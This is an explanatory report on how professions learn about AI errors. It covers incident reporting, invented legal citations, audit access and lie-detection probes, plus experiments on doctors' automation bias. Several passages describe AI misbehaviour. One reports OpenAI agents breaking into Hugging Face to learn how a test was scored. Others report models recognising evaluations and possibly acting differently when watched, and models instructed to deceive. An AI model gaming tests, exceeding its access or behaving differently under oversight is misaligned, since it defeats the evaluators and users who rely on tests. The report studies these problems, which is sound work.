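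Even the full reports might not help much. The form in California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't cover which version was running, what check would have caught the problem, or what users should do differently. According to Ziosi, one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents. Some of the secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to a hospital summary that left out an allergy, but such an error is far too small to fall under California's law.

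A proposal for American hospitals comes closer to the aviation system. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. According to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, the guidance encourages hospitals to record harms and near misses involving AI in their own systems. Examples include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a large drop in performance after an update. Hospitals would remove identifying details and share the reports in confidence with independent bodies such as patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of medical errors.

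This would let hospitals report confidentially to a neutral organisation. Federal law already prevents most courts from using material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, which gives hospitals some protection but not the kind of immunity pilots get. Publication is the weakest part, because hospitals can report to many organisations and the guidance doesn't specify who would combine their reports or how quickly a warning would reach other hospitals that use the same tool. Reporting is also voluntary.

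If the system worked, it could supply useful rules of care. Suppose six hospitals report that a summary tool dropped medicines started in the previous 24 hours. The reports would not show how often this happens, but they would justify telling every doctor who uses the tool to check recent prescriptions separately. The check takes a minute, so the profession could reasonably adopt it before anyone measures the error rate. A rule that took much more of doctors' time, or a decision to abandon the tool, would need better evidence.

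### Invented cases in court filings

The fullest public record of AI errors comes from courts. In 2023 two lawyers in New York, who were suing the airline Avianca for a client called Mata, filed a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases ChatGPT had made up. Elrod (2026) retells the story in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. One of the cases was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and its reference number belonged to a different case. The brief named a real judge on the panel that had supposedly decided it.

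According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers in the Avianca case and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". American lawyers already had a duty to make reasonable enquiries before filing anything. His ruling made clear that this duty covered chatbot output, and that lawyers must at least make sure the cases they cite exist.

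This norm became clear within weeks, much faster than FHFA could approve a credit score or researchers could run a trial. It helped that the error and the remedy were both obvious. Lawyers didn't need to know why ChatGPT invents cases to look one up, which takes a minute or two with access to a legal database. The ruling was also public, so other lawyers could read what the two had done, how they had tried to explain it and how they were penalized.

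Courts still disagree about whether AI needs a rule of its own. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where Elrod is chief judge, considered one after the Avianca ruling. It would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and lawyers commented, and many thought the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to be accurate. The court dropped it and posted a reminder instead. Another court has since changed its rules so that filings must include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

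Users still need to check what a specialised tool produces. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of its tests, even though they look up real documents before answering. Newer tools probably do better, but a lawyer can't tell whether a citation is wrong just by reading it.

### Breaches after the norm was clear

The programmer Simon Willison at first thought the Avianca story would spread widely enough to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called this naive. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had begun a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, and by late May 2025 it held 116 cases from 12 countries. It held 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November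 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Hicks notes that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. They may never have heard of the Avianca ruling, and they don't owe a lawyer's standard of care. But in a February 2026 opinion, Elrod counts 239 cases in which American lawyers were at fault. She adds that if ignorance of the risk was ever an excuse for a lawyer, it no longer is.

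The lawyer in Elrod's case was appealing a sanction against a colleague. Her brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. When the court asked her to explain, she first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming. Wei and Heim's analysis would predict such evasiveness from someone who expects punishment. The court had already found the errors by checking the brief itself.

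Senior lawyers who should have known better have made the same mistake. In November 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer (quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). The prosecutor may not have meant to use AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. After someone pointed out that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally but did not fine the firm.

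Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. A profession can learn from incident reports which check its members should make, but the reports don't ensure that a tired lawyer makes it the night before a deadline. Experiments on how people use AI help explain why such errors get through.

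### What the falling count means

Charlotin's case counts fell during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and says he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

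The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow, however. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older ones since then. If he finds recent cases at a similar rate, part of the decline will disappear. A separate Canadian count was still rising in the spring. National Magazine (2026) reports that courts and tribunals there flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026.

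The database includes only cases in which a court noticed invented material and issued a decision about it. It is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Like drug reports, it has no denominator, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. That number has almost certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the risk per filing may be dropping faster than the count suggests. But the count may also be falling because judges have tired of writing decisions about invented material.

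It's also hard to tell from the database which tools the errors came from. Charlotin has a column for the AI tool, but the entry for a British immigration ruling from November 2025 is only "Implied", because people often don't admit which tool they used. Lawyers who catch an invented case before filing have no reason to tell anyone, so the database lacks the near misses that make aviation's database so useful.

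The errors are also changing. Elrod observes in the opinion that AI now often attributes false quotations or statements of law to real cases, as in the Delaware filing. Invented cases were like the thalidomide injuries because they had almost no other cause. But lawyers have always misquoted and overstated real cases, so these newer errors are more like the heart attacks on rofecoxib. A judge who finds one can't tell whether AI caused it, and a rise in such errors could go unnoticed even as the count of invented cases falls.

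Researchers have measured invented citations in science without relying on complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. Yin conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

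Courts could do the same with free software, described by Hicks, that checks citations against real court records. Running it on every filing in a district for a month would show what share cite nonexistent cases, including those that no opponent or judge noticed. Measuring misquotations of real cases would take more work, because someone would have to draw random samples of briefs from 2026 and from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compare each quotation with the original opinion. If the newer briefs had more errors, AI would be the likely explanation, though other changes in legal practice over those five years might account for part of the difference.

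## Third-party testing with and without access to internals

Incident reports are written only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A third-party evaluator, which is neither the developer nor the user, can look for failures beforehand. It may be a government institute, a non-profit or a firm that the developer hires. Few hospitals or law firms could test a large language model as thoroughly themselves, so they have good reason to want an evaluator's findings. The value of those findings depends partly on how much access the developer gave the evaluator, and researchers disagree about how much access an evaluator needs.

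### Looking inside or testing from outside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Testers can't try every possible input, so they guess which to try and tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. A tester with white-box access can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output, and use it to search for an input that makes the model fail. The tester can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

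Black-box testers also see only the finished product. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, they can't tell whether the model would have been safe without it. A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have outside-the-box access too, such as access to training records, which can help them trace a problem to its cause and choose better tests. To protect trade secrets, a developer could let auditors run any analysis on the model without letting them copy its weights.

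In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, and compare it to crash-testing a car. They contrast it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights. None of these can show how a particular finished model will behave, because a developer can train two models on the same data and still get different behaviour. An auditor has to run the model to find out.

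They also think testing without access to internals has advantages. It reveals few trade secrets, costs relatively little, and lets auditors try situations that haven't happened yet. The same test works on models with different designs, so a hospital can use it to compare two suppliers' tools, or this month's version with last month's.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can miss problems. Around 2017, Facebook's program for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have questioned it much earlier.

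The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither denies that internals and documents can help, and the dispute is mainly about how much an audit loses without them. One experiment, which Goyal, Cen and Ho describe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), suggests it can lose a lot. Researchers had teams search a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access did not. But the successful team had both, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study of methods for detecting deception, in which white-box methods were only slightly better than black-box ones.

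### How far more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether an auditor with little access can make up for it in other ways. In place of a human auditor they used a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task on models for which they already knew the right answers. They varied three things:

- access, which started with the model's final output, then added the raw score behind it, then the activations in one layer after another, working back from the output towards the input
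- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make
- compute, meaning the size of the probe

The study ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and measured how well the probe did. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that sort cases into two classes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

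The gap in approval rates between two groups is a property of a tool's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average. Suppose a lender's tool approves half the applicants in each group. If an auditor tries 50 applications from each group, chance alone will typically put the measured gap off by up to about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, the error shrinks to about one point. An auditor who can run thousands of queries therefore has little need for the model's internals to measure this gap.

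The second task was to catch a developer that falsifies its model's responses. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar query on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. When the probe was given only the final predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. This is no better than guessing, because a yes or no doesn't show which query it answers.

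Access helped much more here. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The total was still only about 0.69, so the average probe with full access would have made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

This kind of cheating threatens an evaluator who tests a model through a special connection that the developer controls. It is a smaller threat to a hospital that tests a tool through the same software its doctors use, because the supplier would have to distinguish the hospital's test queries from the doctors' queries and answer them differently.

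For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with published weights, the largest with 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

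With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.92. On average, 30 times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, which suggests that a developer that wants to protect its secrets could give auditors most of the benefit of internal access by sharing one layer's activations.

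The benefit also depended on the model. Full access added 0.21 to the AUROC for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text. If a regulator studied only one model to decide how much access auditors need, the resulting rule might not suit other models.

### Detectors that fail on new lies

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, a model claimed not to know an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For lies in which a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the AUROC was 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, no better than guessing.

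More training transcripts made these results slightly worse on average, and more access made them worse for some kinds of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which other lies don't contain. An evaluator examining a new model doesn't know what kinds of lie it might produce, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what she could expect.

The experiments have other limits. In the first two tasks the models had five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, so results from them may not apply to a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The language models were much more realistic, but they performed a single benchmark task. The published charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which makes every probe look somewhat better than an auditor should expect.

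The study may also underestimate what testers can do from outside. The probe received a reply's text only as a compressed count of its word pieces. It couldn't look up whether a statement was true or ask a follow-up question, as a person with black-box access can. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Their results show that internals helped this kind of auditor, but a skilled outside tester might still have caught the same lies.

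None of the three tasks resembles finding an omission in a chart summary. When the San Diego tool left out a patient's transplant assessment, the model was probably not lying in the sense these probes are meant to detect, so an auditor with a perfect lie detector might have found nothing wrong.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests on a model and sees no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the tests cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, and for rare failures it is close to

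p = 3/n.

If a tool passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could then get 20 dangerous summaries a year. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every output. If the tool failed just one of the original 3,000 tests, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 630.

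Even these limits depend on the tests being independent and resembling real use. If the evaluator wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, she may have learned little more than she would from 30 tests. If the questions are easier than those doctors ask, the real failure rate could be higher than the calculated limit.

A tester with access to a model's internals may be able to follow a gradient to a failure that random testing would reveal only after hundreds of thousands of attempts. But she won't know how often ordinary users would run into it. To estimate that, she has to test the tool on a sample of real use, which requires only black-box access. A profession deciding whether a tool is safe enough needs both kinds of result.

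A shared standard also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If auditors presume that a tool is acceptable, its developer benefits from giving them little data, because a small test rarely produces enough evidence to reject that presumption. If they presume that the tool is unacceptable, the developer has to supply the evidence that it is acceptable.

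Cen and Alur show why this matters with New York City's law on hiring software, which requires a yearly bias audit. The city's rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant" but do not specify what auditors should presume at the start. If auditors presume the software is fair, employers have a reason to release as little data as they can. And if the software really is fair, the rules make little sense under that presumption, because a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it.

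A hospital could presume that a medical tool's rate of dangerous errors is above 1 in 1,000 until tests show otherwise. About 3,000 tests without a failure would then be enough, but not if the hospital had set the limit at 1 in 10,000, so it should choose the limit before it sees the results.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption has become less safe because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

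The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a much newer model. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't establish a rise from 80%, because considering that something might be a test is different from correctly identifying one.

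The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model considers that it might be in a test during ordinary work. If it did so almost all the time, it could not behave well only in tests. If it rarely did so in ordinary use, that would be more worrying, though a model that recognises a test may not act differently.

But Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and behave differently after release. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, an evaluator learns as little from 300,000 of them as from 3,000. Reading the model's internals could help in principle, but detectors like those of Goyal and colleagues would have to work on deception they were not trained on.

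One advantage hospitals have over professional evaluators is that they can run silent trials on real patients' records. Such a trial differs from ordinary use only in what people do with the results, so the model has very little information to distinguish the two.

### What auditors get to see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to see much more than the public can. They propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

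| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Yes |
| 2: moderate assurance | Months or longer | Some model internals, detailed safety documents, records of decisions and staff interviews | Expected during 2026, with investment |
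| 3: high assurance | Several years | The internals of all the developer's models, with continuous monitoring | Not yet |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Enough to detect a developer that is actively trying to deceive | Not yet |

They recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. So even if the proposal succeeds in the near term, anyone who relies on an audit will have to trust that the developer did not try to mislead the auditors.

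Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their products. They want each report to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Most current assessments are done only once, and companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version.

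From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

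In a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it, the developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

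These terms give auditors a good deal of access, but only to check whether the developer complies with the law's requirements on "frontier AI frameworks" (DLA Piper, 2026), which are written plans for managing catastrophic risks. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is about as high as California's, so everyday errors fall far below it, and the audit would not require anyone to measure how often the model gives wrong answers. An auditor could probably do most of this compliance check from documents and interviews, without running the model.

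Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI evaluator may depend even more on its clients, since there are few developers of advanced AI and, outside a few legal requirements, each can decide whether to give the evaluator access again.

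### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what this dependence can mean in practice. OpenAI invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR has separately set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It had some of these things but not others:

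| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had shut off from its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
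| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

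METR's investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They are unusually open about this pressure, writing that it "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages it affected.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had taken part in the activity under investigation. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

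Even so, the investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from records of the attack alone.

More data also improved the findings. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they criticised the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they revised the report substantially.

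The investigators relied on records of what the agents had done and written, which is a form of outside-the-box access, and did not need the models' weights. A hospital can keep similar records of its own tools. If it stores each input and output with the date and model version, someone can later reconstruct how a wrong summary came about or check whether a newly discovered fault affected earlier patients.

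### What a hospital or law firm can infer

Suppose the developer of the model behind a chart-summary tool passes a level 2 audit. A hospital can then be more confident that the developer ran the safety tests it claims to have run. If the audit covered information security, the hospital also has some independent evidence of how well the developer protects the data it receives, including any patient records.

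Because the standard of care for using these models is unsettled, a hospital could later be judged negligent for a decision that seemed reasonable when it made it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit would also let the hospital show that it had relied on recognised, independent assessment. This is plausible as a defence of the hospital's choice of model, but it would be a weak defence for a doctor who relied on a summary without checking it.

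One reason is that the doctor uses the model through Epic's software, which adds its own instructions. An audit of GPT-4's developer would not have covered those instructions, which may have caused some of the omissions in San Diego. Brundage and colleagues' proposal doesn't cover companies that only build on other developers' models, and they say high-risk settings need their own assessments.

Such audits also concentrate on much larger harms. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the list left out some incidents that had not done very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. An invented case in a legal brief might look just as minor to someone auditing a developer, although courts fine lawyers for it.

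A hospital can still make good use of an audit if it asks the supplier which version and settings the auditors tested, and whether the product still uses them. It should also ask what the auditors could see, what they had agreed not to examine and who paid them. Casper and colleagues hold that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. If the supplier can't answer these questions, the hospital has learned very little about its own tool and will have to rely on its own tests.

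A law firm can check without an audit that a case cited by an AI tool exists, but it is harder to tell whether the tool has missed an important one. The firm could test this by giving the tool 300 legal questions that its lawyers have already researched thoroughly and checking whether it finds the leading cases. This requires only black-box access, and the firm would learn more about how the tool performs on its own work than it would from an audit of the developer. Even if the tool missed nothing in the test, it could still miss a leading case in about 1 in 100 questions, so a lawyer whose argument depends on there being no contrary precedent should also search for one herself.

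## Experiments on whether users catch AI errors

Many professional rules require users to check a tool's output and don't judge the tool itself. American judges, for example, tell lawyers to make sure that the cases a chatbot cites exist. Such a rule works for any tool and needs no access to its internals, but it assumes that a competent person who checks will usually find the errors. Researchers can test this assumption by deliberately putting errors into a tool's output and counting how many of them people catch.

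### Wrong advice on purpose

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen every suggestion. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

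| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The study compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with none, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and radiologists whose tool is wrong once in a hundred cases would have less reason to be on guard.

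Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a bulging artery that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without these false marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that false marks don't sway experts.

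Even trained users can be misled by AI errors. In 2025 researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

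These averages include the three cases to which the researchers added no errors. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it scored only about 62% on the cases with errors (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). The trial had no group without AI and none without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped. But 20 hours of training clearly didn't make the physicians' checking reliable. Newer models would make fewer such errors, but physicians wouldn't necessarily catch more of those that remain.

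### When doctors improved on bad advice

The best evidence for human review comes from a larger experiment on sepsis treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. For each case, they chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible choice.

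The advice came from a real AI system. On the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than the treating doctors' decisions, but it did worse in complex cases. Always following its single recommendation in the experiment would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped, but it does show that doctors can receive a lot of poor advice without doing measurably worse.

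They managed this mainly by altering the advice. When a recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with a little more fluid. These choices were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away. Some physicians copied the recommendation, and they weren't significantly less likely to copy a poor one than a good one. Sivaraman and colleagues also tried showing several options to consider, or options to avoid, to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. Neither format led to better decisions than physicians made unaided. Seven physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient or reconsider the case, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

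Doctors can't correct a missing transplant assessment the way they can correct a dose that is somewhat too low, because the summary gives them nothing to adjust.

In another 2026 experiment, physicians did better overall with a language model's help, but the sources they checked sometimes misled them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and gave up 23 right answers.

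Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported the model's answer, which is roughly what a rule to check the sources requires. When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign sources at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, so a supporting source was usually a good sign, but a physician can read one and still end up with the wrong answer.

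### Warnings, explanations and confidence scores

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants judged whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave them correct advice on all but one kind of picture, which it always got wrong.

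In the first experiment, one group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second learned that 80% were correct, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. The first two groups had the same information, but only the group that heard about errors did significantly better than the group that heard nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted pictures.

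A general warning that AI can be biased and wrong also reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment tested the warning again and added a group without AI. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, participants with AI advice made errors 32% of the time if they had been warned and 35% if they had not, while participants without AI made errors 4% of the time. More than 80% of the people who had AI advice said they had noticed mistakes in it, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still followed it on many pictures that they could easily have judged by themselves. Clinicians with real patients might be more careful, but their tasks are also much harder.

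Explanations do no better at helping people reject wrong outputs, the test proposed earlier. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The explanations made people more likely to accept right advice, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students, in which misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate and correct ones did not significantly improve them.

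According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output. This could help a reviewer decide what to check first, if less probable outputs are wrong more often. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on six kinds of document work in finance. With a tool that gives no confidence levels, a reviewer has to check everything. When the tool cited its sources and gave confidence levels, checking the least confident 49% was usually enough to keep the remaining errors below 1%. No reviewers took part, so this result in effect assumes that a reviewer catches every error in what she reads.

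For summaries, the stated confidence barely distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). A doctor who checked only the sentences with the lowest stated confidence would do little better at finding errors than one who checked sentences at random.

### Checks that settle the question

How much a rule to check can achieve depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Check | Time needed | What can still be wrong |
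|---|---|---|---|
| Proof written for a computer | Run the checking program | Computer time | The theorem may not say what people think it says |
| Citation of a court case | Look it up | A minute or two | The case may not support the point |
| Valve grade in a chart summary | Open the cardiology note | A minute or so | The note may be wrong |
| Claim that a summary is complete | Read the whole chart | Most of the time saved | The reader may miss the same fact |
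| Prognosis for one patient | Wait | Months or years | One outcome can't show that a probability was wrong |

The most decisive check is in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees could not check all of it, so in 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite it as a formal proof. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales et al., 2017) describes the result, which the team completed in 2014 with the proof-checking programs HOL Light and Isabelle.

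Nobody now has to repeat the original calculations behind the proof of the Kepler conjecture or trust the software that performed them. Mathematicians need only trust the checking programs and confirm that the theorem proved is the Kepler conjecture. The same kind of check works whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. It can replace trust in the tool, but only where people can define exactly what counts as correct, and nobody can do that for a summary that contains everything a particular doctor needs to know.

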